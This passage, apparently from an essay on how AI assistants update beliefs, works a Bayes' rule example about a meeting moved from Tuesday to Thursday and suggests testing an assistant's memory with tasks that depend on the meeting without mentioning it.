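After learning E, a person's confidence in H should equal her earlier confidence in H on the assumption that E is true. Suppose the assistant initially gives Tuesday a probability of 0.9 and Thursday 0.1. It then receives an email from the organiser that says Thursday. Suppose also that the chance of such an email is 0.95 if the meeting is on Thursday and 0.05 if it is on Tuesday, since organisers make mistakes. The new probability of Thursday should be

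(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.68

Real assistants, like people, don't have to match this figure exactly, but the email should have a much larger effect than a user repeating "Thursday" five times. If both had the same effect, the assistant would be following the most recent text instead of weighing evidence.

Researchers can copy a conversation with a language model at any point and put each question to a different copy, so that no question influences the answer to the next. People can't be copied, so asking Ruth about her uncle at noon would remind her of him and might affect what she said at one o'clock.

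A question about the meeting also acts as a reminder, because it directs the assistant to the text that mentions Tuesday. Ben, who kept driving towards the closed bridge, would have answered correctly if his wife had asked him about it at breakfast. His failure showed only when nobody mentioned the bridge. The best tests would therefore include tasks that depend on the meeting without mentioning it. For example, the user could ask the assistant to book a week of travel, and the researchers could check whether it kept Tuesday free.
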